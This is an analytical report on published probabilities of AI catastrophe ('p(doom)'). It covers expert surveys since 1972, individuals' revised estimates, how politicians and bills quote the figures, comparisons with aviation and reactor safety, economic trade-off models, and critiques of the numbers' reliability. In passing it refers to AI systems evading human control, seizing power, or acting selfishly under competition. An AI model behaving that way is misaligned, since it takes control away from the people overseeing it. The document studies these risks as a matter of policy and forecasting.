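Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to general outlook. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that large mammals died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum asked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on every subject or only on AI, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, since the historical record supports the other side.

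Personality may matter too. The sceptics met more deadlines and answered more emails, which suggests they were more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience. These are only guesses, because each group had 11 people and no one was given a personality test.

For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Following peers is sensible if they have learned something, but it can also make estimates within a group rise or fall together.

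## Have the estimates risen since the first ones were published?

Since 2023 some well-known people have raised their estimates sharply, and in 2026 several employees of AI companies published high estimates for the first time. Survey answers have changed much less. AI researchers have been asked one question about catastrophe in nearly the same words since 2016, and their median answer was no higher in 2023 than in 2016. Comparisons that go back further are less certain because many of the early estimates weren't about AI.

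### Before deep learning

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists about the future of machine intelligence, including the risk that machines would eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report that about half of those who answered this question called the risk negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming. Michie collected verbal ratings rather than probabilities, so we can't tell whether researchers are more worried now than they were then.

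The first widely quoted numbers came a generation later.

| Who and when | Figure | Event and deadline | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Leslie, philosopher, 1996 | 30% | Human extinction within five centuries | Any |
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25% | Existential catastrophe; no deadline | Any |
| Martin Rees, 2003 | 50% | Present civilisation doesn't survive to 2100 | Any |
| Oxford conference survey, 2008 | 5% (median) | Human extinction by 2100 | Superintelligent AI |
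| Shane Legg, 2011 | 5–50% | Human extinction within a year of human-level AI | AI |
| Müller and Bostrom's survey, 2012–13 | 18% (mean) | Existential catastrophe if human-level AI exists; no deadline | AI |

Leslie, Bostrom and Rees estimated humanity's overall prospects, so their figures can't be the starting point for a trend in AI risk. The estimates also cover different periods and outcomes. Leslie's 30% over five centuries is about 7% per century if the risk is constant, while Rees gave 50% for a single century but included the collapse of civilisation, which many people could survive. Bostrom listed the ways humanity might die out roughly in order of probability, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a simulation and it gets shut down.

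Anders Sandberg and Bostrom ran the 2008 survey informally at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19% from all causes, including 5% each from superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons. Twelve years later, Ord gave AI a 1 in 10 chance and grouped nanotechnology with other risks that totalled 1 in 50. AI made up a larger share of the risk in Ord's estimates, but this compares the views of one group of conference attendees with those of one philosopher.

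When Legg gave his range, he said that nobody had a good estimate. His deadline is unusual because it depends on when human-level AI arrives. If he came to expect that ten years sooner, his range would stay the same unless he also changed his mind about how dangerous the AI would be.

Müller and Bostrom's survey is the first that resembles the later surveys of researchers. They asked people to assume that machines can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". These are the mean answers for it:

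| Group | People invited | Response rate | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guests at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Guests at two conferences on AGI and its risks | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The overall mean of 18% depends heavily on the AGI conferences, whose attendees were the most worried and the most likely to reply. Weighting each group by the number of people invited to respond would lower the mean to about 12%. Some sceptics also refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, to see whether they differed from the rest, but only three responded.

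### One question since 2016

ESPAI's organisers adopted this question with small changes. They describe the worst outcome as "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and ask people to assume a more capable kind of AI that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues published the first results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues put the question to a similar group in 2019, as reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), nearly all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

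| Survey | Median for an extremely bad outcome | Even odds of human-level AI by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2019 (Zhang and colleagues) | 2% | 2060 |
| 2022 | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 5% | 2047 |

The fall from 5% to 2% in 2019 may mean only that a few more people chose a smaller round number. The general outlook had hardly moved since 2016, going from 0.52 to 0.59 on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 is "on balance good", a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also changed the definition for most people, asking about machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical worker, instead of every task. The new definition sounds less drastic, which could have lowered the estimates, but a smaller group given the old one didn't differ significantly in overall outlook.

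Estimates fell between 2022 and 2023, although the median did not reflect this. Grace and colleagues report that the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and that the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, these drops are very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion.

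The fall is surprising because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and the expected date of human-level AI moved 13 years closer. Less time to prepare ought to make a bad outcome more likely. The mean answer to ESPAI's separate, direct question about extinction or disempowerment did not fall (15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023). However, only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so a change of three points could easily have gone undetected.

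Going back another decade makes little difference. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a mean of 8%, close to the 9% from 2023. Only 29 of them replied, and they were considering a less capable kind of AI, so the similarity may be partly luck. The survey's headline figure is higher, at 18%, mostly because it includes participants from the AGI and philosophy conferences, so comparing it with the 2023 figure would make experts' estimates appear to have halved.

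In ESPAI's 2024 round, the median for the direct question rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. If about half of the respondents saw this version of the question, as in 2023, chance could just about explain a rise that small. In the same round, the forecast date for human-level AI moved earlier again, to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

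Other answers in these surveys changed much more than the probabilities did. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Respondents also read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a very capable AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. In 2016, 39% placed this problem in the top two of five levels of importance, and 33% thought it harder than other problems in AI. In 2023 the shares were 54% and 57%. Researchers came to take the problem more seriously without giving a higher probability of disaster. They may have come to regard the same 5% risk as large.

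### People who revised their own figure

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that his estimate of the probability of doom had risen from about 20% to over 80% in roughly two years. His odds went from about 4 to 1 against doom to more than 4 to 1 in favour, a roughly 16-fold increase. If he reasoned by Bayes' rule, he must have seen evidence about 16 times as likely in a world heading for doom as in one that wasn't. Lists that quote the figure rarely give his reason. "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans", a paper he published that year, argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that act selfishly, which may account for part of the change.

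Mowshowitz's estimate rose much less, from the 60% usually given in lists compiled in 2023 to about 70% now. Christiano has said that his own answers can vary by more than ten points from one day to the next, so this rise may not mean much.

The blogger Liam Robins published both of his calculations, which makes his change the easiest to examine. In Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he explains why he raised his estimate from 3.38% in 2025. He starts from a list of claims that would each contradict the case for doom, compiled by the podcaster Liron Shapira, and gives each a probability. He changed three:

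| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon | 15% | 5% |
| Greater intelligence makes an AI morally good | 30% | 15% |
| People can identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over | 20% | 30% |

The first two changes make doom more likely and the third makes it less likely. Many people in AI safety had feared that AI would go from harmless to deadly in a single jump. Robins thinks the past year has disproved this, because there were several serious but survivable incidents, and companies and governments reacted to them. Together, the changes raised the estimate based on his own reasoning by only 4.7 percentage points, from 37.5% to 42.2%.

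The rest of the rise comes from how he adjusts that estimate for other considerations. In 2025 he cut it by a factor of more than ten, because predictions of doom have always failed, superforecasters expect humanity to be fine, and AI developers and officials didn't seem alarmed. He has since dropped two of these reasons. He now thinks that religious prophecies are the wrong comparison for warnings from leading scientists, and that developers and officials can miss a danger or see it and carry on. He kept the superforecasters but reduced their weight from 80% to 60%, partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Their median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 0.88%, so his new figure is

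0.4 × 42.22% + 0.6 × 0.88% = 17.42%

If Robins had used the new method in 2025, with the same figure for the superforecasters, he would have got about 15.5%. New evidence about AI therefore accounts for about 2 of the 14 percentage points, and the change of method for the other 12. Robins says that most of the increase comes from the method. He also admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged logarithmically. Averaging the logarithms of the odds, with the same weights, would have given about 5%, a small rise instead of a fivefold one.

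Carlsmith also raised his estimate, from 5% to more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano said in September 2026 that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

Some estimates have fallen. In March 2023 Scott Alexander put the chance of doom at about 33%, in an essay on why he was less pessimistic than some of his friends, and two years later he said about 20%. He wrote in the essay that he went back and forth, so the drop may be another case of ordinary variation. The median among the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration fell from 25% to 20% in eight weeks.

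These cases are a poor guide to how often people raise their estimates. Someone who drifts from 10% to 8% will probably not tell anyone, while someone who goes from 3% to 17% has a reason to write an essay about it, and journalists have a reason to quote someone who goes from 20% to 80%.

### Changed minds, different people or different questions

Published estimates could rise because the same people have become more worried, because different, more worried people are now answering, or because the figures refer to a broader event or a different deadline. The evidence can rule out some of these explanations in particular cases, but it can't show how much each contributed to the overall change.

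The main obstacle to telling whether researchers have raised their estimates is that the surveys don't follow individuals. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half the respondents probably hadn't entered their area when the 2016 survey took place. The median estimate stayed at 5%, but individuals may have become more worried while less worried newcomers joined. Newcomers could also have caused a rise in the median, had there been one, without anyone changing their mind.

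Zhang and colleagues contacted 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and they could match 49 with their earlier answers. They used this group to track forecasts of AI progress, such as the date of human-level AI, but combined its answers about good and bad outcomes with everyone else's. The 49 had moved their date for even odds of human-level AI from 2062 to 2076, which could be chance in so small a group, but three years of progress had certainly not made them expect it much sooner.

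Differences between groups can be much larger than any change over time in the researchers' series. In the same few months, Müller and Bostrom got 24% from one group and 6% from another. More recently, the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median of about 50% on a question adapted from one that researchers had answered with 5%. Differences in recruitment may also explain an apparent fall. The XPT's AI experts gave a 12% chance in 2022 that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and LEAP's experts gave 5% in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the two panels separately, and the events of those four years seem unlikely to have reassured the same people this much.

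The public statements of 2026 have a similar problem. When someone gives a number for the first time, the published average can rise even if that person has thought the same for years. Hubinger's figure was new to most readers, but he may not have raised it recently.

Two estimates from the same person can also differ because they are for different events. Kokotajlo's overall figure was 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report and 70–80% in 2025. The 65% covers only catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems seize power, while the later figure is for "doom" with no deadline, so he could have held both views at once.

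The time frames of the estimates have changed even more. Participants at the 2008 conference gave a 5% chance of extinction by AI over 92 years. Hubinger's lower limit of 10% is only twice that, but it covers a period about a ninth as long, so he is far more pessimistic about the near future than they were.

Expecting AI sooner raises an estimate with a fixed deadline even if nothing else changes. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI, once it exists, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe soon afterwards. She then reads about rapid progress and raises her chance that it will arrive by 2040 from 20% to 60%, and by 2100 from 80% to 95%. Her estimates become

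| Estimate | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2040 | 2% | 6% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 8% | 9.5% |
| Catastrophe if human-level AI exists | 10% | 10% |

Her estimate for 2040 triples, although she thinks the technology is no more dangerous than before. ESPAI's "extremely bad" question corresponds to the bottom row, because it is conditional on human-level AI existing and has no deadline. Researchers could therefore expect human-level AI much sooner, as they did in 2023, without raising their answer.

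The superforecasters' estimates follow this pattern. Robins quotes their medians from LEAP's survey of May and June 2026, which are for nearly the same event as in the XPT, the death of at least a tenth of humanity:

| Superforecasters | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| LEAP, 2026 | 0.1% | 2.4% |

The estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, even though about half the time to the deadline had passed without a catastrophe. The estimate for 2100 rose by only about an eighth. The simplest explanation is that superforecasters now expect dangerous AI sooner but consider it about as dangerous as before. The two panels may not contain the same people, and estimates as small as 0.01% and 0.1% may partly reflect a habit of choosing round numbers. But both panels consist of superforecasters and the event they forecast hardly changed, so this comparison isolates the effect of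 time better than one between Rees in 2003 and Hubinger in 2026.

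## How are the numbers used in politics and lawmaking?

Politicians mostly quote probabilities of AI catastrophe to show that experts are alarmed, and rarely use them in calculations. These are some occasions when people gave lawmakers a figure or campaigned with one.

| Date | Who and where | Figure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Andrew Ng, US Senate forum | 1 in 10 million for extinction within a century | To play down the risk |
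| 25 March 2026 | Senator Bernie Sanders, in a bill | Hinton's 10–20% for AI wiping us out | To justify a halt to building data centres |
| 9 September 2026 | Senator Ted Cruz, on television | Musk's 10–20% for AI destroying humanity | To support legislation on catastrophic risks |
| September 2026 | Care2, in a petition to Senate leaders | "10 percent" for extinction | To demand a binding federal safety law |
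| 5 October 2026 | Jacob Coxon, New York City Council hearing | Above 50% for humanity losing control of AI | To warn about the companies' present course |
| 5 October 2026 | Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, same hearing | "1% or 10% or 20%" | To argue that the exact figure doesn't matter |

Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and electricity prices. It lists ten warnings, including Hinton's range and Bill Gates's prediction that humans "won't be needed for most things". If Congress passed the bill, it would affirm only that Hinton gave this range. The quotation gives no time frame, and the bill omits that Hinton's own impression was above 50% before he deferred to other people.

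Sanders usually argues without giving a probability. When he announced the bill in a February speech (Congressional Record, 2026), he said Hinton had told him there was "a real chance" of losing control to AI. After Hubinger posted his estimate in September, Sanders stressed that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger, according to Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'*. His August letter to three company heads (Sanders, 2026) relied on the companies' own promises to stop if their models became too dangerous, and on incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. Because OpenAI has admitted that attack, opponents can't dismiss it as a guess, as they can a probability.

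According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, Cruz told the television programme *The View* that Musk had given him the 10–20% estimate on Cruz's podcast the year before. Cruz, a conservative Republican, and Sanders, a socialist, quoted the same range in support of very different laws. The estimate can put AI on the agenda, but it doesn't determine which laws politicians support.

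Care2's petition *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, which had more than 29,000 signatures, changed Hubinger's statement. It attributed one man's figure to "AI insiders", gave "more than 10%" as 10%, and paired the figure with a warning about 2030, although the decade Hubinger referred to ends in 2036.

At the New York hearing, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked four AI companies to quantify the worst-case risk. OpenAI's Dwyer answered "I don't know" and called all three levels of risk, including 1%, unacceptable, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. Menin concluded that no company there could quantify the risk and called the answers "troubling at best", according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). If even 1% is unacceptable, OpenAI should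 be developing more powerful models only if it thinks the risk is below 1%, or that the risk would be higher if it stopped. Dwyer's answer doesn't show which it believes.

Coxon, who gave no probability when he resigned, told the council that "on the current path" humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this "could end in human extinction". His estimate assumes the current path and covers only loss of control, so reporting it as a better than even chance of extinction misquotes him.

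### The statement that left the number out

The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, published its one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023, and more than 350 researchers and executives signed it. When it came out, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was consulting over 100 executives and experts about how to legislate, according to the Grand Haven Tribune's *Experts*. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament.

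Because the statement gave no probability, people who disagreed about the size of the risk could sign it together, and nobody could dismiss it by attacking a figure. It also has no deadline or condition that a journalist could leave out, so it has been quoted much more accurately than Hubinger's post. But it does little to help a government decide how much to spend or what to forbid. It ranks AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but in Ord's table the chance of an existential catastrophe is about 30 times higher for engineered pandemics than for nuclear war. The statement also committed the company heads who signed it to very little.

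British campaigners have mostly followed the statement's approach. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to prohibit superintelligence, helped Lord Fairfax prepare a speech to the House of Lords in January 2026. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), he opened with a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that may evade human control. Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* cites the same warning, along with Amodei's remark that powerful AI could in the worst case destroy all life on Earth.

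ControlAI also drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September, the day before Hubinger's estimate reached the British news. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes the estimate as background to the bill, but the estimate can't have prompted it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban and that the government declined.

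Darren Jones, a former minister, made a case for government intervention that doesn't depend on a probability estimate. He wrote that opinions ranged from the end of humanity to "marketing hype" and that governments had to step in "either way", according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. This argument works for modest measures such as testing but is weaker for a ban, which would be a serious mistake if the warnings were hype.

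In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders also cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good and 74% thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate it. Neither result is about the probability of extinction, and people can hold both views because they worry about jobs or electricity bills.

### Aircraft and nuclear reactors

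Regulators set numerical limits on the risk from aircraft and nuclear reactors, so Axios' comparison with Boeing can be quantified. In the United States, a system failure that would destroy an aircraft must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per year for serious damage to a reactor's core.

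Spread evenly over ten years, a 10% risk is about 1% per year, or 1.2 in a million per hour. That is about 100 times the benchmark for reactors and 1,200 times the limit for aircraft. A limit for human extinction ought to be much stricter than either, because an airliner carries only a few hundred people and damage to a reactor core may kill nobody.

However, Hubinger's figure is one person's judgement about systems that don't exist yet. Engineers calculate the risk to an aircraft from the measured failure rates of its parts, and they can check the result against millions of hours of flight. The ratio between the two figures therefore doesn't measure how unsafe AI is.

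The comparison is more useful for deciding who has to prove what. An aircraft maker that told the regulator "we don't know the risk" wouldn't receive a certificate. According to The Indian Express' *NYC Council hearing on AI risks*, Dwyer accepted a similar principle in New York, saying that companies shouldn't train models without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control. Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, and nobody has to settle whether the risk is 1% or 20%.

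Somebody still has to judge whether the case is strong enough. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Representative Ro Khanna called in September for a federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. But stopping one AI company, unlike grounding an unsafe aircraft, may not remove the danger, because its rivals could still build the same system.

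### Weighing extinction against growth

People accept some risk from aircraft because flying is useful, so another approach is to ask how much risk AI's benefits would justify. The economist Charles Jones does this in "The AI Dilemma" (2024). In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction in every year that people use it, which happens to be close to Hubinger's lower limit. Society decides when to stop, and stopping ends both the growth and the risk. It should carry on as long as

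growth rate / yearly risk > value of a year of life / a year's consumption

The left side is 10% / 1% = 10. Jones puts the right side at about 6 for people today, so they should start using AI. As they get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and survival matters more by comparison, so the right side rises. They should stop using AI when it reaches 10.

When that happens depends on risk aversion, which in this model means how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

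| Effect of each doubling of consumption | Stop after | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves life as much as the last one | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Improves life half as much as the last one | 4.5 years | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

So people who agree about the danger could accept either a one-in-three or a one-in-25 chance of extinction, depending only on how much they value becoming rich. The probability also matters a great deal. If the risk were 0.1% a year instead of 1%, the more cautious society in the second row would continue for about 27 years.

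Jones also considers AI that helps people live longer. In that case, even cautious people would accept much higher risks, because they are trading one chance of dying for another. For lawmakers, the weakest assumption is probably that society can stop AI development whenever it likes, since no single government controls it everywhere.

Growiec and Prettner's "The economics of p(doom)" (2026) compares several futures, from extinction to an economy of abundance, and weights people's welfare in each by that future's probability. It concludes that even a low probability of extinction justifies large spending on AI safety, and that in some cases people would be better off never building AI that can do all human work.

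By the standards of ordinary safety policy, even a low probability of catastrophe can justify large spending. US regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth over $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. This calculation assumes that the spending would remove the risk, and nobody knows how much safety research reduces it.

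### How opponents of regulation answer

If correct, Ng's figure of one in 10 million would make the expected loss from extinction too small to affect policy. Others reject the figures altogether. Huang called Hinton's unscientific, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such estimates are too unreliable for policy. President Trump gave no estimate. He said in September that he had no concerns about extinction but worried about what would happen "if we don't win AI", according to The Indian Express's *US lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn of extinction*.

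The third answer is that delaying AI would also delay its benefits. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that favours innovation, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower prices.

This objection is stronger than the other two because it can be right even if the risk is real. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year. Delaying it by a year would then cost 6 million lives. With more than 8 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points:

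6 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.07%

For someone who puts the risk at 10%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least a hundredth of that risk. At the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, the delay would have to remove about a fifth of the risk, and at Ng's estimate no delay could be worthwhile. So opponents who cite the downsides of delay also need a view on the probability, even if they never state one.

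### Laws and official assessments

No law or official assessment discussed here uses a probability of extinction to decide what developers may do. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models above a certain cost and amount of computing power. It aimed to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Newsom objected that a model's size and cost were poor indicators of its danger, and wanted rules based on evidence of how AI systems were developing. SB 53, which he signed a year later, refers to a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, but does not specify how probable a risk must be to count as material.

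The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. But it presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" when its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, not when experts' p(doom) estimates reach a certain level. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence by its abilities, such as matching human thinking across many fields or carrying out a plan to disempower humanity. A court can examine a model's abilities or training records, but it could not determine whether the model's risk of causing extinction was 4% or 6%.

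Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, also used words instead of numbers when it briefed Burnham in November 2026. He read part of its letter aloud to a committee of MPs. The institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. British intelligence analysts have an official scale for such judgements, on which "likely" means 55–75% and "highly unlikely" means 10–20%. The conclusion Burnham read out used neither term, so the MPs couldn't tell whether the institute meant 15% or 60%.

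## Do these numbers mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who reject both high and low estimates, made the best-known case against p(doom) in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that nobody can estimate this particular risk well enough for governments to rely on the result. They think people should ask for the evidence behind a probability of extinction by AI, just as people would if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. They largely accept that one-off events can have probabilities, and they don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises LEAP. When they reissued the piece in autumn 2026, they wrote in a preface that the numbers influence politics more than ever and are no more rigorous than before.

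In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: by counting similar past cases, by calculating from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a record of good judgement. They argue that all three fail for AI.

### No past cases and no theory

An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk might change by 20% depending on the reference class, meaning the set of past drivers it counts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that good enough for selling insurance. Freitas Groff's starting estimates of the probability of extinction by AI differed by a factor of more than 1,000 depending on the reference class.

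The best reply comes from Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Most people find that absurd, which shows that they know something. They know, for example, that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more dangerous than a new kind of nutcracker. A probability expresses how likely someone thinks an outcome is after weighing such considerations, even if they are weak.

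Alexander is right that weak evidence can still rule out some answers. But his starting point of 50% depends on how one divides the future. Someone equally ignorant about extinction, permanent disempowerment and a good outcome would give extinction a one-in-three chance. The considerations he lists also can't settle whether the answer is 0.1% or 10%, the range most of the dispute is about.

Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. There is no equivalent theory for AI catastrophe. Some researchers have estimated how much computing AGI will need by assuming that it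 needs about as much as a human brain, but their estimates don't show whether people would lose control of it. Derivations like Carlsmith's don't provide such a theory either, because their inputs are personal judgements.

### No record of skill

People often trust a forecaster who can't fully explain a number. Alexander's example is the forecasting group Samotsvety giving a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events that the group gives a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, so an oil trader would do better with its figures than with random ones. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), by a Metaculus employee, defends the use of such numbers in policy, partly because probabilities let people track who forecasts accurately.

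Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can be skilled at predicting elections and similar events. They doubt that this skill carries over to extinction, just as a good record on elections wouldn't make someone credible about aliens. They also argue that nobody could check whether it carries over.

Waiting, for instance, provides very little evidence about whose estimate is better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of catastrophe per century and a rival gives 10%. The first therefore gives a 99% chance of a century without catastrophe, and the second gives 90%. If that century passes without one, a reader who started with no preference should favour the first forecaster by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1, which raises the reader's confidence in that forecaster from 50% to 52%. The table repeats the calculation for more pessimistic rivals.

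| Rival's forecast per century | How far one quiet century favours the 1% forecast | Quiet centuries needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 to 1 | 31 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 5 |
| 95% | 20 to 1 | 1 |

If a deadline passes without a catastrophe, that can refute a very high estimate, but it hardly helps to choose between moderate ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of over 95% can't be tested this way yet, because it applies only if someone builds superintelligence. A catastrophe would favour a 10% estimate over a 1% estimate by 10 to 1, but if it caused human extinction, nobody would be alive to compare them.

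Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that a track record on other rare events would have to be impossibly long to show which forecasters are better. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

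These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule. If all the questions were about events with true probabilities between 0 and 1%, about 1,000 would be enough, because the better forecaster would expect about five of the events to happen and the other would expect ten. Testing people on rare events is therefore difficult but possible, though a good record on rare floods and bank failures wouldn't show that someone is good at forecasting what a superintelligence would do.

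Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave out reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict AI should have to justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for a political argument, but readers can't tell from the essay which bias is larger.

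### The forecasts that have come due

The XPT included short-range questions so that the organisers could later compare participants' accuracy with their views on existential risk. By mid-2025, 38 of these had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports the results. Both groups underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave in 2022 to what AI systems went on to achieve:

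| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities for the four results gives about 1 in 32,000, but that assumes the results were independent. They weren't, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of progress would get all four wrong, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

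Overall, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. For example, the experts expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

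Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so a reader can't use the results to choose between the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI and the AI experts' 3%. Participants with good reciprocal scores, who were good at predicting each other's answers, tended to give lower estimates, but the results weaken the case for those estimates because participants who were good at predicting events showed no such tendency. The test was not very sensitive, though. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and few of the questions were about catastrophe.

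The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their estimate of the risk, but perhaps not by much. Even when the organisers told them to assume AGI by 2070, their median for extinction rose only to 1%, so faster progress can't by itself raise their estimate to Hubinger's 10%.

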